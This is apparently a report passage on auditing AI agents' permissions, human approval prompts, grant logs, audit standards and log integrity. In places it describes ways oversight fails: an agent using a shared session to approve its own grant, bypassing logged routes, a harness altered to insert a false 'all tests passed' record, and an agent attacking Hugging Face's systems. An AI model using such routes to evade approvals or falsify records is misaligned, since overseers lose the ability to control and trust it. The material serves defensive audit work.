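Even for tx-19, the email that met P-7, no record shows whether Alvarez had opened the attachment before approving it. Alvarez approved the email four seconds before the gateway delivered it. Article 14 of the EU AI Act will require that people overseeing high-risk systems can understand those systems' limitations and stay aware of automation bias, the tendency to over-rely on a machine's output. The duty applies from December 2027 for some uses and August 2028 for others. Zhao notes that a log of confirmations is not evidence that overseers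 understand the limitations or are aware of the bias.

Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reported that Claude Code users accepted 93% of permission prompts. By August 2026 the figure was 97%, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). A high approval rate alone is weak evidence that users aren't paying attention, because most prompts concern harmless commands that a careful reviewer would also approve. Testing their attention requires showing them a command they should refuse.

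Anthropic tested whether users refuse dangerous permission requests by having 1,053 paid professional testers use Claude Code in an environment set up for the study. At some point, Anthropic changed the text of one permission prompt to a clearly dangerous command, though approving it did nothing dangerous. Only 143 testers, or 13.6%, refused. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts. Claude Code's auto mode, in which a model makes the decision, blocked 89% of the same commands.

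The 13.6% figure may be imprecise for several reasons. Anthropic published it to justify making auto mode the default. The testers may have been careless because none of their own code was at risk, though knowing they were being evaluated should have made them more careful. The fall from 17% to 5% may be partly because people who click quickly see more prompts, and so made up more of the testers still working after 50. Even so, only a very large correction would make these approvals good evidence of careful review.

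*From Delegation to Action Approval* (Wu, Wermke and colleagues, 2026) reports a survey of 203 users of coding agents, recruited through social media, referrals and a paid panel. Of these, 64% said they often approved at least one type of agent action without close review. By type of action, the share ranged from 21% for reading secrets and other sensitive files to 36% for using the internet, outside interfaces or connected tools. The overall figure was 61% among people who carefully reviewed the agent's code and 67% among everyone else, a difference that was not statistically significant. Among developers aware of a security or privacy problem with agents, 70% often approved without close review, compared with 43% of those who knew of none. Wu and colleagues suggest that heavier users may both hear about more incidents and approve more casually, but the association remained after they adjusted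 for how much people used agents.

Whether people become less careful with experience is harder to establish. In *Habituation at the Gate*, Yu, Jia and colleagues (2026) studied 400 people who repeatedly reviewed code changes that agents had submitted to public projects, mostly in the first half of 2025. The share of reviews ending in approval rose from 27.9% in each reviewer's earliest tenth of reviews to 42.4% in the latest tenth. Comments on specific lines of code fell from 1.01 to 0.79 per review. The agents may have written better code by then, and the study did not measure quality directly. But reviewers who became more approving also tended to comment less, and approval of human-written changes in the same projects fell over the same months. Yu and colleagues think habituation under a growing workload fits these results best. Reviewing finished code is a different task from answering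 a permission prompt, so the study is only indirect evidence about grants.

Part of the problem is what the prompt shows. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of problems with agents and files, and found that user review contributed to 105 of them. In 80 cases the user had switched on automatic approval, and in 31 the prompt was uninformative (some reports fell into both groups). For example, a prompt to run "python3 setup.py" looks routine, but approving it authorises whatever code the script contains, so even a careful user could not make an informed decision from the prompt alone.

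People seem to do better with clearer prompts and fewer of them. *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026) describes an experiment in which 34 people outside the software industry each approved or denied 18 actions by a simulated assistant. Each prompt described the action in plain language, including any recipient or amount. Seven of the actions went beyond what the user had requested, and participants denied about 60% of these. They denied nearly 80% of attempts to announce publicly that the user was travelling, but only 12% of attempts to phone the airport to confirm a flight, which many people would have been happy with. The actions were milder than the dangerous commands in Anthropic's study, so the prompts alone cannot explain the gap between 60% and 13.6%.

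An approval in a log may not represent a new decision. Anthropic found that by June 2026, 49.5% of active users of Claude Code's command-line version had written a rule that allows some shell commands without asking. Most of those rules were very broad. 5% of users allowed any command, and another 43% allowed any program in a language such as Python, which is nearly as permissive. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of software practitioners, warns that repeated approvals may also reflect habit, fatigue or a wish to keep moving. A grant log should therefore distinguish a decision about a specific action from a standing rule that someone set months earlier.

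An assessor can learn something about how attentive reviewers are from a good log. It helps if the log records when each request appeared, when the reviewer answered, what information they saw, and how many requests they had already handled that day. A reviewer with 400 approvals, no refusals and a median response time of one second is probably not reading the requests. Yu and colleagues recommend flagging long unbroken runs of approvals for a second look. A firm could also copy Anthropic's method and occasionally insert a harmless request that ought to be refused. None of this would change the verdict on tx-19, because the approval P-7 requires doesn't have to be thoughtful.

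### One approval for a batch, or one for each action

If people stop reading after 50 prompts, an obvious remedy is to ask less often, which P-7 allows by letting one grant list several documents for one recipient. Zhao argues that approving each action separately may encourage automation bias, and that a grant for a limited batch is just as easy to check afterwards. Suppose an agent must send 30 documents to outside counsel. The lawyer could answer 30 prompts or approve one grant that lists the documents' hashes and the recipient. Either way, the assessor can match each delivery to an approval. If the agent then tried to email one of the documents to a journalist, the grant would not cover it, and the new request would be unusual enough to stand out.

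Agent products already have several ways to avoid asking for approval at every step. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026), which maps the design options for approvals, describes systems in which the user decides once on a whole plan. Devin, a coding agent, asks for approval of its plan and later of the finished code. Other products run the agent in a sandbox, an isolated area where its actions need no approval, and ask only before it acts outside the sandbox.

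Some evidence suggests that people take larger decisions more seriously. Anthropic reports that Claude Code users reject 39% of the plans it presents, compared with 3% of individual permission requests. But users may often reject a plan because it is a poor way to do the job, even if it is safe. The higher rate suggests that users read plans, but it does not establish that they would notice a dangerous step in one. Asking less often may also have a limited effect. In Anthropic's experiment, testers near the start of a session, before much fatigue could have built up, still approved about five out of six dangerous commands.

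Broad permissions given in advance have worked poorly. In Yan's experiment, another 35 participants set one standing rule ("allow", "ask" or "never") for each of four categories: spending money, sending or publishing, deleting, and reading private information. The share of unrequested actions they blocked was about 20 percentage points lower than among participants who reviewed each action individually. They also did not reliably save time, counting the time spent setting the rules, and felt no less in control.

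The failure came mainly from actions that people approved. Of the 148 unrequested actions that went ahead, a person had approved 133, and only 15 ran automatically. Participants chose "ask" for 114 of the 140 rules, so most decisions came back to them as prompts, and they approved 67% of the unrequested actions they saw. People who reviewed every action individually approved 40%. The experiment does not show why the group that set rules approved more, and the two groups did not see quite the same prompts. But the results do suggest that people are reluctant to commit to a rule for a whole category. Every private-data action in the experiment was unrequested, so "never" would have blocked them all without stopping any requested action, yet only 10 of the 35 participants chose it.

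This is evidence against wide categories such as "send or publish", which specify neither a recipient nor a fixed list of files. P-7's batches are much narrower, as in "Send these 30 files to this lawyer". Yan suggests a middle option in which the system could propose a rule for one recipient after the user repeatedly approves messages to them, and keep asking about new recipients.

Narrow batches also have drawbacks. If one of 30 documents is a misfiled confidential memo, one click releases it with the other 29, and every email still meets P-7. A lawyer who saw the memo on its own might have caught the mistake. A grant that lists hashes also cannot cover a summary the agent hasn't written yet, so approval has to wait until the summary exists. And the longer a batch stays open, the more likely circumstances are to change before the last email goes out.

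A loosely worded approval is worse evidence than one that lists a recipient and a hash, because an assessor has to interpret what it covers. Anthropic tested an early version of auto mode on 52 real cases in which Claude Code had gone beyond what the user wanted, and the model that reviews actions missed 17% of them. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the reviewing model had identified the danger but wrongly treated the action as one the user had already consented to. One user had said "clean up the PR" (a pull request, or proposed code change), which does not authorise overwriting the project's history. An assessor reading such an approval months later would have the same difficulty, with less context.

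For routine work such as the 30 documents, a short-lived batch approval that displays every item is probably better. Separate approval makes more sense for actions that are rare and hard to undo, provided there are few enough that people still read the requests. Despite its results, Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to live systems.

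## How assessors review access, and what audit standards require

An assessor can follow the document agent's emails one at a time because the case involves one agent and one policy, but a company with hundreds of agents needs a procedure. Many companies already have one for employees, called an access review, in which someone periodically checks who has access to what and removes access that people no longer need. The same steps work for agents, although several of them go wrong in different ways than they do for employees.

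### The inventory

A reviewer starts with a list of agents. ISACA, a professional association for IT auditors, recommends that every agent in live use have a basic governance record. It covers what the agent is for, who owns it, which tools and actions it is allowed, how it delegates work and how the company will eventually retire it. Many companies probably have no such records. ISACA cites a Cloud Security Alliance survey of 383 IT and security professionals, which found that fewer than 25% of organisations had formally adopted policies for creating or removing AI identities. (Oasis Security, which sells identity products, commissioned the survey.)

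The usual problem with an inventory is missing agents. Software platforms can list their own agents, but not everyone else's. Snowflake's *AI Agents Inventory in the Trust Center AI Security tab (Preview)* (2026), for example, describes a list of the Cortex Agents, Snowflake's own product, in a customer's account. That list would omit an agent that runs elsewhere and queries the same data through an ordinary service account.

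To test whether the list is complete, the reviewer needs a second source that the list's author doesn't maintain, such as invoices from model providers or the authorisation server's list of clients. Suppose the law firm's register lists 34 agents, its authorisation server has issued tokens to 41, and 31 appear on both lists. The two lists together name 44 agents, ten of which are missing from the register. The three that appear only on the register may be retired or, worse, may be using stored API keys and never requesting a token from the server.

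The overlap gives a rough idea of how many agents are on neither list. Biologists estimate an animal population by marking one catch and counting the marked animals in a second. Their formula gives 34 × 41 / 31, or about 45 agents, which suggests that only one is missing from both lists. But the formula assumes that being on one list doesn't make an agent more likely to be on the other. Agents from carefully run projects tend to be on both lists and those from careless projects on neither, so the true number is probably higher.

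### Permissions and documented need

The reviewer next exports the permissions of every agent on the list and works out what each agent can actually do. The evidence is the exported file, the query that produced it and the time it ran. Without the query, nobody can tell whether a filter left out some accounts or the export stopped at a limit of 1,000 rows. To check that the export is complete, the reviewer can watch someone run the query, or pick a few permissions known to exist and confirm that they are in the file.

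The reviewer then compares these permissions with a written statement of what each agent needs. For tools, ISACA recommends a registry that records each approved tool's owner, business need, data access, side effects, approved version and next review date. A reviewer can check whether an agent has tools that are missing from the registry or is running unapproved versions. The version matters because an update can change what a tool does.

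Comparing an agent's current permissions with its statement of need often fails because someone wrote the statement by copying the permissions. The two then match perfectly, but the match doesn't show that the agent needs that access. A statement that the business owner wrote before the agent went live is much better evidence than one the developer wrote the week before the review.

Assessors should also include the log of tool calls in the comparison. ISACA gives the example of an agent authorized to draft replies to support tickets. To write better replies, it looks up customers' purchase histories, cross-references their bills and searches the complaint logs. Its credentials allow all of this, but the people who approved it to draft replies had not agreed to these searches. The owner has to decide whether the permissions are too broad or the statement of need is out of date.

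### Tracing grants and approvals

The reviewer takes a sample of grants and looks for the approval behind each one. *AC-2*, a guide to account management from the security vendor UpGuard, advises companies to record the requester, the approver, the type of account, the access granted and the business justification. The grant should have the same scope as the approval and should start after it. Problems to look for include an approval for "email access" that became a right to email any domain, a requester who approved their own request, and an approval that someone added after the grant to complete the file.

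The source of a sample determines which errors a reviewer can find. A sample of approval tickets can never include a grant that nobody approved, because that grant has no ticket. To find unapproved grants, the reviewer must sample from the authorisation server's list of grants and then look for the matching tickets. It is easy to sample from the tickets by mistake, since the ticket system is often the most convenient place to start.

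Tracing from approvals to grants finds different errors. A manager may have approved access for 30 days, but the administrator who set it up left out the expiry date. For a similar reason, Zhao recommends matching an agent's log with an independent record in both directions. Zhao takes the terms for this from ISA 315, an international auditing standard, which are occurrence (the recorded events happened) and completeness (the record includes every event).

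When agents delegate work to other agents, assessors have to trace the work through more steps. ISACA suggests asking for a map of which agents can call which others and the credentials they use at each stage, then tracing one finished piece of work back to the original human request. A single case can quickly show that the company has no audit trail, but it can't establish how often a trail has gaps.

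### How many grants to sample

A clean sample is weaker evidence than it may seem. If a share *p* of all grants is improper and the reviewer checks *n* grants at random, the probability that the sample contains no improper grant is

(1 − p)^n.

If 5% of grants are improper, the probability that a random sample of 25 includes none of them is 0.95^25, or about 28%. The reviewer needs to sample 59 grants to bring that probability below 5%, or 299 if only 1% of grants are improper. Dividing 3 by the proportion of improper grants gives a good approximation of the sample size needed.

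By the same formula, an assessor who checks 25 grants and finds no problems can be 95% confident only that fewer than about 11% of all grants are improper.

The formula assumes a large pool of grants. In a small pool, each grant checked is a larger share of the total, so the reviewer can check fewer. If a firm has 200 grants and 10 are improper, a sample of 51 is enough.

A more doubtful assumption is that the reviewer recognises every improper grant in the sample. Suppose they recognise 60%, about the share of unrequested actions that people denied in Yan's experiment with plain-language prompts. If 5% of grants were improper, the reviewer would find none in a sample of 59 about 17% of the time, and would need to sample 99 grants to get that chance below 5%. Better information about each grant may therefore help more than a larger sample.

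Random sampling is also a poor way to find a few dangerous grants. If a company has 500 grants and five of them let an agent move money, a random sample of 59 will miss all five about 53% of the time. The reviewer should check all five and sample the rest. Permissions that many agents inherit from one template also need separate treatment. They are usually all proper or all improper, so checking 20 of those agents is closer to making one observation than 20.

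When a question depends only on recorded fields, software can test every grant, so assessors have no reason to sample. Software can check whether each grant has an expiry date, whether the approver was on the list of people entitled to approve it, and whether the agent's owner still works at the company. It can also match all of the law firm's March deliveries to grants, because P-7 depends on recipients, hashes and times.

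Software is less dependable at judging whether a task needs a permission. The automated audits in *CatchBench* produced many false alarms here, and a free-text reason such as "needed for the project" contains little that a program can use. It is sensible to have software check the recorded fields of every grant and people judge need in a sample.

### Withdrawn access

The assessor also checks that withdrawn permissions no longer work. AT&T's *Access Control High Impact* (2018), an assessment form based on an older version of the US government's control catalogue, lists the usual evidence. The assessor examines lists of active accounts, recently disabled accounts and employees who recently left, checks system records of each account's last login, and interviews the people who manage accounts.

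These lists work less well for agents. According to UpGuard, the process most often breaks down between account management and the HR department, which has to report that someone has left. When an agent's project ends, there may be no department responsible for reporting it. Companies often disable accounts after a period of disuse, such as 90 days, but a forgotten agent that runs every night will never be inactive that long. If the agent acts for an employee who has changed jobs, its last login will also look normal.

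A withdrawal entry in the grant log does not prove that access has ended. A signed access token may continue to work until it expires if the service checks only the signature and expiry time, without checking with the authorisation server whether the token has been withdrawn. A second key may also be stored on a disk. The best evidence that access has ended is the service's refusal of a harmless request, such as reading a test file, sent with the old credential after the withdrawal. A reviewer should test every route the agent had, because removing one may leave others open.

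### Owners' certification and exceptions

The agent's owner then certifies that the agent still needs each remaining permission. The reviewer keeps the signed list, the date, the information the owner saw and any changes the owner asked for. The common failure is that the owner approves everything without looking.

The low refusal rate in Anthropic's test of permission prompts suggests this is a serious risk. Certification is a different task, so the result does not carry over directly. An owner certifying permissions is not holding up a half-finished job, which should help. But a form listing 300 permissions is at least as tedious as a series of prompts, and owners may not know what every technical name means.

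A reviewer can test how carefully owners read the form by adding a few false entries, such as a permission to read payroll data for an agent that schedules meetings. These entries should exist only on the form, so that approving one gives nobody real access. Approving a false entry shows that the owner wasn't reading carefully, but rejecting them all provides only some evidence of care. If an owner catches each false entry with probability *q*, the chance of catching all five is q^5, which is 5% when *q* is about 0.55. A perfect score on five entries is therefore compatible with missing more than four in ten. Combining results from many owners would give a better estimate of how well certification works across the company.

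It also helps to put the agent's task, the date of last use and a plain description beside each permission. The owner still shouldn't make the final decision, particularly if they built the agent and losing access would inconvenience them. The Cloud Security Alliance's *Auditing Guidelines for AI Customers (AIC)* calls for governance oversight to prevent the people who manage AI systems from influencing or controlling the assessment.

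Some excess access will remain, perhaps because a tool offers no narrower permission. The company should record each exception with the reason, the person who accepted the risk, any extra safeguard and an expiry date. Exceptions tend to become permanent when someone renews them at every review without asking whether the reason still applies, so the reviewer should compare the list with the previous one. The reviewer should separately list any grants they could not assess because a record was missing, since nobody has accepted the risk of those.

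### What the standards accept as evidence

Audit standards differ in which parts of this procedure they require. A company can satisfy some standards with a configuration, while others require logs covering a period or a test in which someone tries to make a control fail.

| Rule | Is configuration enough? | Logs over a period | Working test |
|---|---|---|---|
| NIST AC-2 and AC-6 | No | Yes, for account approvals and use | Available to the assessor |
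| SOC 2, Type 1 | Often, with a description of the controls | No | Not of the agent's behaviour |
| SOC 2, Type 2 | No | Yes | Of the company's controls, but not necessarily of the agent |
| EU AI Act, Article 12 | No, the system must be able to record events | Yes, over the system's lifetime | Not of access limits |
| AIUC-1 | No | Yes | Yes, at least every three months |

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) publishes *Security and Privacy Controls for Information Systems and Organizations* (SP 800-53), a catalogue of controls that federal agencies must use and many companies adopt. Under its account management control, AC-2, an organisation must specify the privileges of each account, require approval for new accounts, monitor how people use accounts, and review them at a frequency it chooses. An addition to the control, AC-2(4), requires automatic audit records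 whenever someone creates, changes, enables, disables or removes an account. These records are similar to a grant log, but they track changes to accounts rather than permissions.

AC-2's examples of account types include service accounts, which many agents use. AC-6 requires least privilege for users and for programs acting on their behalf, so assessors can apply it to agents without modification. Neither control specifies how to determine what access an agent needs.

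A companion guide, SP 800-53A, lets assessors examine documents, settings and records, interview staff, or test a control by using it and comparing the result with what should happen. The AT&T form's first entry for AC-2 lists only documents to examine and people to interview, so an assessor could complete it without trying to log in to a disabled account, although NIST insists that assessments are not about checklists or generating paperwork. In a related guide for contractors that handle sensitive government information, NIST lets the customer set the depth and coverage of the assessment. Two companies can therefore both say their access controls were assessed against NIST standards when one assessor read a policy and the other tried to break in, so a buyer should ask which methods the assessor used.

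**SOC 2 and HITRUST.** Three SOC 2 criteria directly concern access. CC6.1 covers technical protections for information, such as access-control software. CC6.2 covers authorising users before they receive credentials and removing those credentials when access is no longer authorised. CC6.3 covers granting, changing and removing access according to people's roles, with attention to least privilege. Each company designs its own controls to meet these criteria, and the auditor tests those controls. For example, if a company commits to reviewing all service accounts quarterly, a Type 2 auditor would look for evidence that the reviews took place. The criteria do not require anyone to test whether a prompt can make an agent open the wrong folder. Zeltser's *What to Make of AIUC-1, a New AI Agent Certification* notes that SOC 2's scope does not include risks specific to agents.

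HITRUST, whose security certifications are common in American healthcare, has a least-privilege requirement for AI systems. In r2, its most thorough assessment, assessors score written policy, procedure and implementation separately, so a good policy document isn't enough. A configuration can be part of the evidence that the company has implemented a technical limit.

Article 12 of the EU AI Act requires high-risk AI systems to be able to record events automatically throughout their lifetime. According to Zhao, this duty has been postponed to 2 December 2027 for the uses listed in Annex III, such as recruitment, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in the regulated products covered by Annex I, such as medical devices. Other provisions require companies to keep any logs they control for at least six months. Many office agents will fall outside these rules because the Act classifies systems as high-risk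 by their use or the product they belong to.

As Zhao points out, Article 12 does not name the records that would settle a particular claim, which is a weakness for access reviews. A system could log every input and output and still not record who approved a grant. The minimum storage period may also be too short, because the log entry for the approval of a year-long grant could be deleted before the grant expires.

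**AIUC-1.** This standard, written specifically for agents, goes furthest in requiring working tests. The Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, a start-up usually known as AIUC, launched it in 2025. AIUC's *Response to Consultation*, which it sent to the Financial Stability Board, an international body that monitors the financial system, reproduces the release of 15 July 2026. AIUC updates the standard every quarter, so the details may change. Six of its requirements bear on access:

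- A003 requires limits on the agent's access to data, based on the task, the user's role, the agent's role and the context.
- B006 requires safeguards against actions beyond the agent's intended scope and privileges.
- B007 requires controls on people's access to the AI system, with reviews at least quarterly.
- D003 requires restrictions on tool calls, for example by validating their arguments before they run.
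- D004 requires outside experts to test tool calls at least every three months.
- E015 requires logs of the system's activity.

B007's quarterly reviews cover the people who use and administer the system, so a company could complete all of them without ever reviewing the agent's own grants.

AIUC also divides the controls under each requirement into "shoulds" and "mays". Several controls that an access reviewer would most like to see are "mays", including permissions that last only for one subtask, protection against silently inherited permissions, and logs of each tool call's arguments. A "should" in D003 calls for tracking all tool calls, but a buyer cannot assume from the certificate alone that the agent's log contains details such as the recipient of each email, which an assessor would need in order to check compliance with a policy like P-7.

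AIUC uses the risk of an agent making an unauthorised refund to show how different kinds of evidence fit together. The company being assessed provides the configuration that authorises and validates tool calls, the transaction limits, and records of the agent's calls. An assessor then tries to get the agent to take unauthorised actions and reach restricted data. Each kind of evidence compensates for a weakness in the others, since a limit may look right in the settings but fail in use, and a log may show no unauthorised refunds because nobody has tried to get one yet.

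According to Sensiba, an audit firm with provisional accreditation for AIUC-1, the auditor must review production code, configuration and logs, and the agent must also be tested with thousands of adversarial prompts. These prompts test the model and its restrictions together, so the results are hard to use as evidence about access. An agent whose service account can open 500 folders may pass because the model refuses every improper request, but the agent might still use the excess access if given a new model or a cleverer prompt. To test the permission, the assessor has to bypass the model and send a forbidden request directly with the agent's credentials. Both tests are worth doing, and an assessment report should state which one the agent passed.

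The tests are also not a random sample of future attacks. If an agent passes 3,000 prompts without a failure, its failure rate on similar prompts is probably below 0.1%. But an attacker needs only one prompt that works, and can look for kinds that the tests didn't include.

Sigman (2026), who works for Schellman, the first accredited auditor, describes the usual process in *What is AIUC-1*. The company seeking certification first decides which agents to include, normally starting with those that carry the highest risk. AIUC's team looks for gaps and helps the company fix them, then runs the technical tests. An auditor then evaluates the evidence. The process typically takes four to eight weeks. Sensiba explains that the auditor's report goes to AIUC, which issues the certificate.

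AIUC therefore helps to prepare the agent, tests it and certifies it. It also wrote the standard, accredits the auditors and sells the insurance that certification makes available. Zeltser compares this with the credit rating agencies that took payment from the companies they rated, an arrangement that contributed to inflated ratings before the 2008 financial crisis. AIUC's founders reply that they would lose money on insurance if certified agents caused losses. That incentive is real, but its strength depends on how much insurance AIUC sells compared with certification. AIUC discloses a commercial interest and recommends that certificates never replace an institution's own judgement.

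Frequent testing is AIUC-1's main advantage over an annual audit. By comparison, the Cloud Security Alliance's *Auditing Guidelines for Application Providers (AP)* tells auditors to check that independent audits take place at least every 12 months, and to look for records of attacks staged by independent specialists. But Zeltser notes that the AIUC-1 certificate reflects only the annual audit, so a buyer must ask separately for the latest quarterly results. The buyer should also find out which agent, tools, model versions and data flows the audit covered, because the vendor chooses these and may have had a version of the agent certified with fewer tools than the one it sells.

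## Whether the records are complete and who wrote them

For every log that a standard accepts as evidence, the assessor has to decide how far to trust the system that produced it. A log has integrity if its entries have not changed since the system wrote them. It is complete if it contains every event it should record, and accurate if its entries are true. Suppose the law firm's document agent sends four emails but logs only three, and records the wrong recipient for one of those. If nobody changes the log afterwards, it has integrity, but it is neither complete nor accurate.

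In July 2025 an employee of Pistachio, a security training company, noticed that Microsoft 365 Copilot, an office assistant, sometimes read a file without the access appearing in the customer's audit log. Microsoft fixed the fault in August but told him it had no plans to notify customers, according to Pistachio's *Copilot Broke Your Audit Log, but Microsoft Won’t Tell You*. heise online's *AI assistant* (2025) reports that another researcher had described the fault at a conference in August 2024. Some logs may therefore have been incomplete for a year. A check for altered entries could not have found the gap, because the missing accesses were never logged.

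### What hash chains and signatures protect

Software usually protects a log's integrity with hashes. In a hash chain, the hash of each entry also covers the hash before it:

h_i = H(h_{i−1} ‖ r_i),

where r_i is entry number i, H is the hash function and ‖ joins two strings. If someone edits entry 40 in a log of 200, its hash changes, and so do the hashes of the 160 entries after it. *Audit Trails for Accountability in Large Language Models* (2026) describes a simple version, in which a program recomputes the chain from the start and reports the first mismatch.

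Anyone who controls the whole log can edit an entry and recompute all the later hashes, or cut off the end of the log. *BioFirewall* (2026), which describes a screening system for genome-design agents, points out that the beginning of a valid chain is also a valid chain, so a log that has lost its last 50 entries looks like one that was always shorter. To detect these changes, someone outside the operator's control has to hold a recent hash and the number of entries, a practice called anchoring. A firm that anchors its log every midnight can still rewrite the day's entries at 5 p.m. *AuthGuard-R* (2026), which concerns robots controlled by language models, suggests that high-risk deployments anchor after every privileged action.

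A digital signature identifies the private key used to sign an entry, and anyone can check it with the matching public key. But if the agent's operator holds the private key, the operator can also sign false entries.

Nian and colleagues grade logs on a scale of four integrity levels. Each level leaves a weakness that an assessor should ask about.

| Level | Protection | Remaining weakness |
|---|---|---|
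| 0 | None | Anyone with write access can change entries unnoticed |
| 1 | Append-only storage, which prevents deletion and reordering | No hash or signature would reveal a change if the storage failed to enforce this |
| 2 | Hash chain | Whoever controls the log can recompute the chain, unless an outsider holds a hash |
| 3 | Signatures on entries or batches | The key holder can sign false entries or leave events out |

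Many agents are still at level 0. *Toward Securing AI Agents Like Operating Systems* (2026) reports that most keep their log in a simple text file that a malicious tool can overwrite. Nian and colleagues explain that signing an old log protects it only from that point on, and someone may already have altered it.

### What the records have to contain

Integrity is one of five dimensions that Nian and colleagues consider necessary for auditing an agent:

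- *Action recoverability*: can the assessor establish what the agent did?
- *Lifecycle coverage*: do the records include the retries, refusals, approvals and handovers around each action?
- *Policy checkability*: do they contain enough to decide whether the agent complied?
- *Responsibility attribution*: can the assessor trace an action back through tools and other agents to the person who started it?
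- *Evidence integrity*: can the assessor detect changes to the records?

A log can score well on a crude measure of any of these dimensions and still be useless. If it lists every database query but omits what the agent requested in each one, it covers 100% of the actions, but an auditor couldn't reconstruct any of them. Nian and colleagues therefore measure the share of actions recorded separately from the share of necessary fields recorded for each action. They let the company set the passing score for each measure, and they have not yet audited a deployed system on all five dimensions.

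The proposition about missing fields, which determined what the law firm's grant log had to contain, is part of policy checkability. The proof is that a policy can be decided only if the relevant recorded steps together contain every field it needs, and combining steps cannot produce a field that none of them contains.

An assessor should therefore be careful about which fields to treat as required. The firm cannot show that an email met P-7, its email policy, without the attachment's hash. But if the grant log is complete and contains no grant for that recipient, the email violated P-7 regardless of what was attached.

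### Why an agent's signed log cannot support the claim

Zhao proves what an agent's own log can establish, using a model with two kinds of writer. The audited party, which is the agent and the team that runs it, writes its own log and may sign it. It can leave out actions, but it never records one it did not take. Independent writers, such as the mail gateway and the authorisation server, are outside the audited party's control and accurately record whatever passes through them. If they record an approval from a signed-in account, the account's holder gave it.

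A rule for reaching verdicts is sound if it never labels a false claim "supported" or a true one "contradicted". Zhao's main lemma concerns two possible histories that leave identical records, where the claim is true in one and false in the other. A sound rule must return "undecidable" in both, because identical records lead to the same verdict, and either "supported" or "contradicted" would be wrong in one of the histories.

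An agent's log alone can never support the claim that the agent had a valid grant for every email it sent, because any log could omit an email sent without one. A log that lists emails *a* and *b*, both with grants, would be the same whether the agent sent only those two or also sent *c* without a grant and left it out. The log's signatures and hash chain verify in both cases because they cover only the entries for *a* and *b*. Anchoring the log with an outside party does not help, since that party receives the same hash in both cases.

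Refuting the claim that the agent had a grant for every email it sent takes much less evidence than proving it. Suppose the gateway logged the delivery of email *c*, and other evidence establishes that the agent sent it. Suppose the grant log is also complete for the whole period in which someone could have issued a grant for *c*, and contains none. Then the agent sent *c* without a grant, and the claim is false even if the records of other emails have gaps.

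To support the claim, the assessor needs independent records that would show any further violation, and independent evidence of each approval and the arguments it covered. If only the agent's side recorded an approval, the records could look the same even if no person gave it. Zhao presents these conditions as necessary. They are not sufficient, because a complete gateway log is little use if the agent can send email by another route.

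The same argument applies to vendors' claims. *Mandato* (2026), which describes a system that checks agents' calls against signed mandates, states that auditors can verify completeness without trusting the operator. The system chains its records and has an outside service timestamp them in batches. These measures can reveal that an entry was removed after it was timestamped, but not that a call never reached the system. Whether the records include every call the agent made therefore depends on whether the agent could bypass the system.

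### Shared accounts and operators who control every log

A shared account can undermine this argument in two places, one of which is the identity of the sender. The lemma explains why it was impossible to tell from the gateway's log who sent the extra email recorded in March, since the entry would be the same whether the agent or a person had sent it.

Many companies give an agent a person's credentials. Every later log then attributes the agent's actions to that person, as *Five Primitives for Governing Autonomous AI Agents at Runtime* (2026) points out. *Identity Management for Agentic AI* (2025) recommends credentials that identify both the person and the agent. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) adds that each agent should have a lasting identifier linked to a named owner and should never use shared or borrowed accounts.

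Shared access can also produce false approvals, which are probably more dangerous. If the agent can use Alvarez's signed-in browser session, it may be able to approve its own grant, and the authorisation server will record that Alvarez approved it. All three logs will be consistent, so the assessor may support a false claim. An approval prompt on a separate phone makes this harder, provided the agent has no access to the phone.

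When an agent acts on another company's systems, the evidence about who was responsible may be split between companies. *Who Owns This Agent?* (2026) describes an incident in which Hugging Face, which hosts AI models, stopped an autonomous agent's attack on its systems. OpenAI separately found unusual activity in the evaluation that had produced the attack. An affected service can log an agent's actions without knowing which account is behind them. The model's vendor has logs linked to accounts, but may have no efficient way to find the right session.

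The model is also weak where it assumes that the second writer is independent. At the law firm, the identity team exports the grant log and the IT department provides the gateway log. An auditor can reasonably treat both departments as independent when checking whether the team running the agent followed the firm's policy. But if a client sues the firm over a leaked document, neither department is independent, because both belong to the firm being sued.

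A firm that controls every log could delete an email from both the agent's log and the gateway's, or add a backdated grant. The lemma then applies to all three logs together, so they cannot support the claim. Strictly speaking, they cannot refute it either, because someone might have deleted a genuine grant. But a firm has little reason to destroy evidence in its own favour, so an assessor who has ruled out an accident, such as a failed storage migration, could still give a missing grant considerable weight.

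An outside copy helps, but how much depends on who is in dispute. *Agent Flight Recorder* (2026) notes that anyone relying on the integrity checks in AWS CloudTrail, Amazon's log service for its cloud, has to trust Amazon. That is fine for a dispute between the law firm and its client, but not for one with Amazon.

### What an outside record catches

In *Hearsay*, Dai, Yang and colleagues (2026) studied how much these problems matter in practice by examining the records that harnesses write. They first audited sixteen agent frameworks, mostly for coding agents, and found none that kept a record an outsider could check without trusting the program that wrote it. Three kept their own append-only log, one of them with a checksum, and the other thirteen kept no such log. A language model made these judgements and had to quote a file and line for each. A model from another vendor agreed on fifteen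 of the sixteen and also found no framework that qualified. The audit needed public source code, so it excluded products such as Claude Code.

Researchers added a hash chain to aider, a coding agent, and made aider write false records as it ran. In 14 runs, it left out one of the model's replies. In another 14, it added a sentence the model had never produced, stating that every test had passed. The hash chain passed verification in all 28 runs because aider had computed the hashes from the false records.

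Records can also be wrong when nobody interferes with them. Dai and colleagues ran unmodified SWE-agent with GPT-5.5 as its model. Its records lacked 37 of the 412 tool calls that the model proposed, and 19 of the 28 runs had gaps. Of the missing calls, 21 were in replies that contained several calls, which SWE-agent does not accept, and 14 had an argument it rejects. SWE-agent refused these replies and asked the model to try again, but it saved neither the replies nor its refusals. The other two missing calls remain unexplained.

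At least 35 of the missing calls therefore never ran, so the gap is less serious than losing records of completed actions. But an assessor who wants to know whether an agent kept trying something forbidden also needs records of the refused calls. Across 365 unaltered records from five harnesses, the researchers found 33 that would mislead a reader, 31 of them from SWE-agent.

They also tested whether a careful reader could notice a false record. They removed, rewrote or added one entry in each of 115 records, then showed readers the original and the altered copy separately.

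| Reader | Altered copies judged altered | Originals judged altered |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 49% | 5% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 85% | 42% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 49% | 20% |
| People (majority of three) | 37% | 10% |

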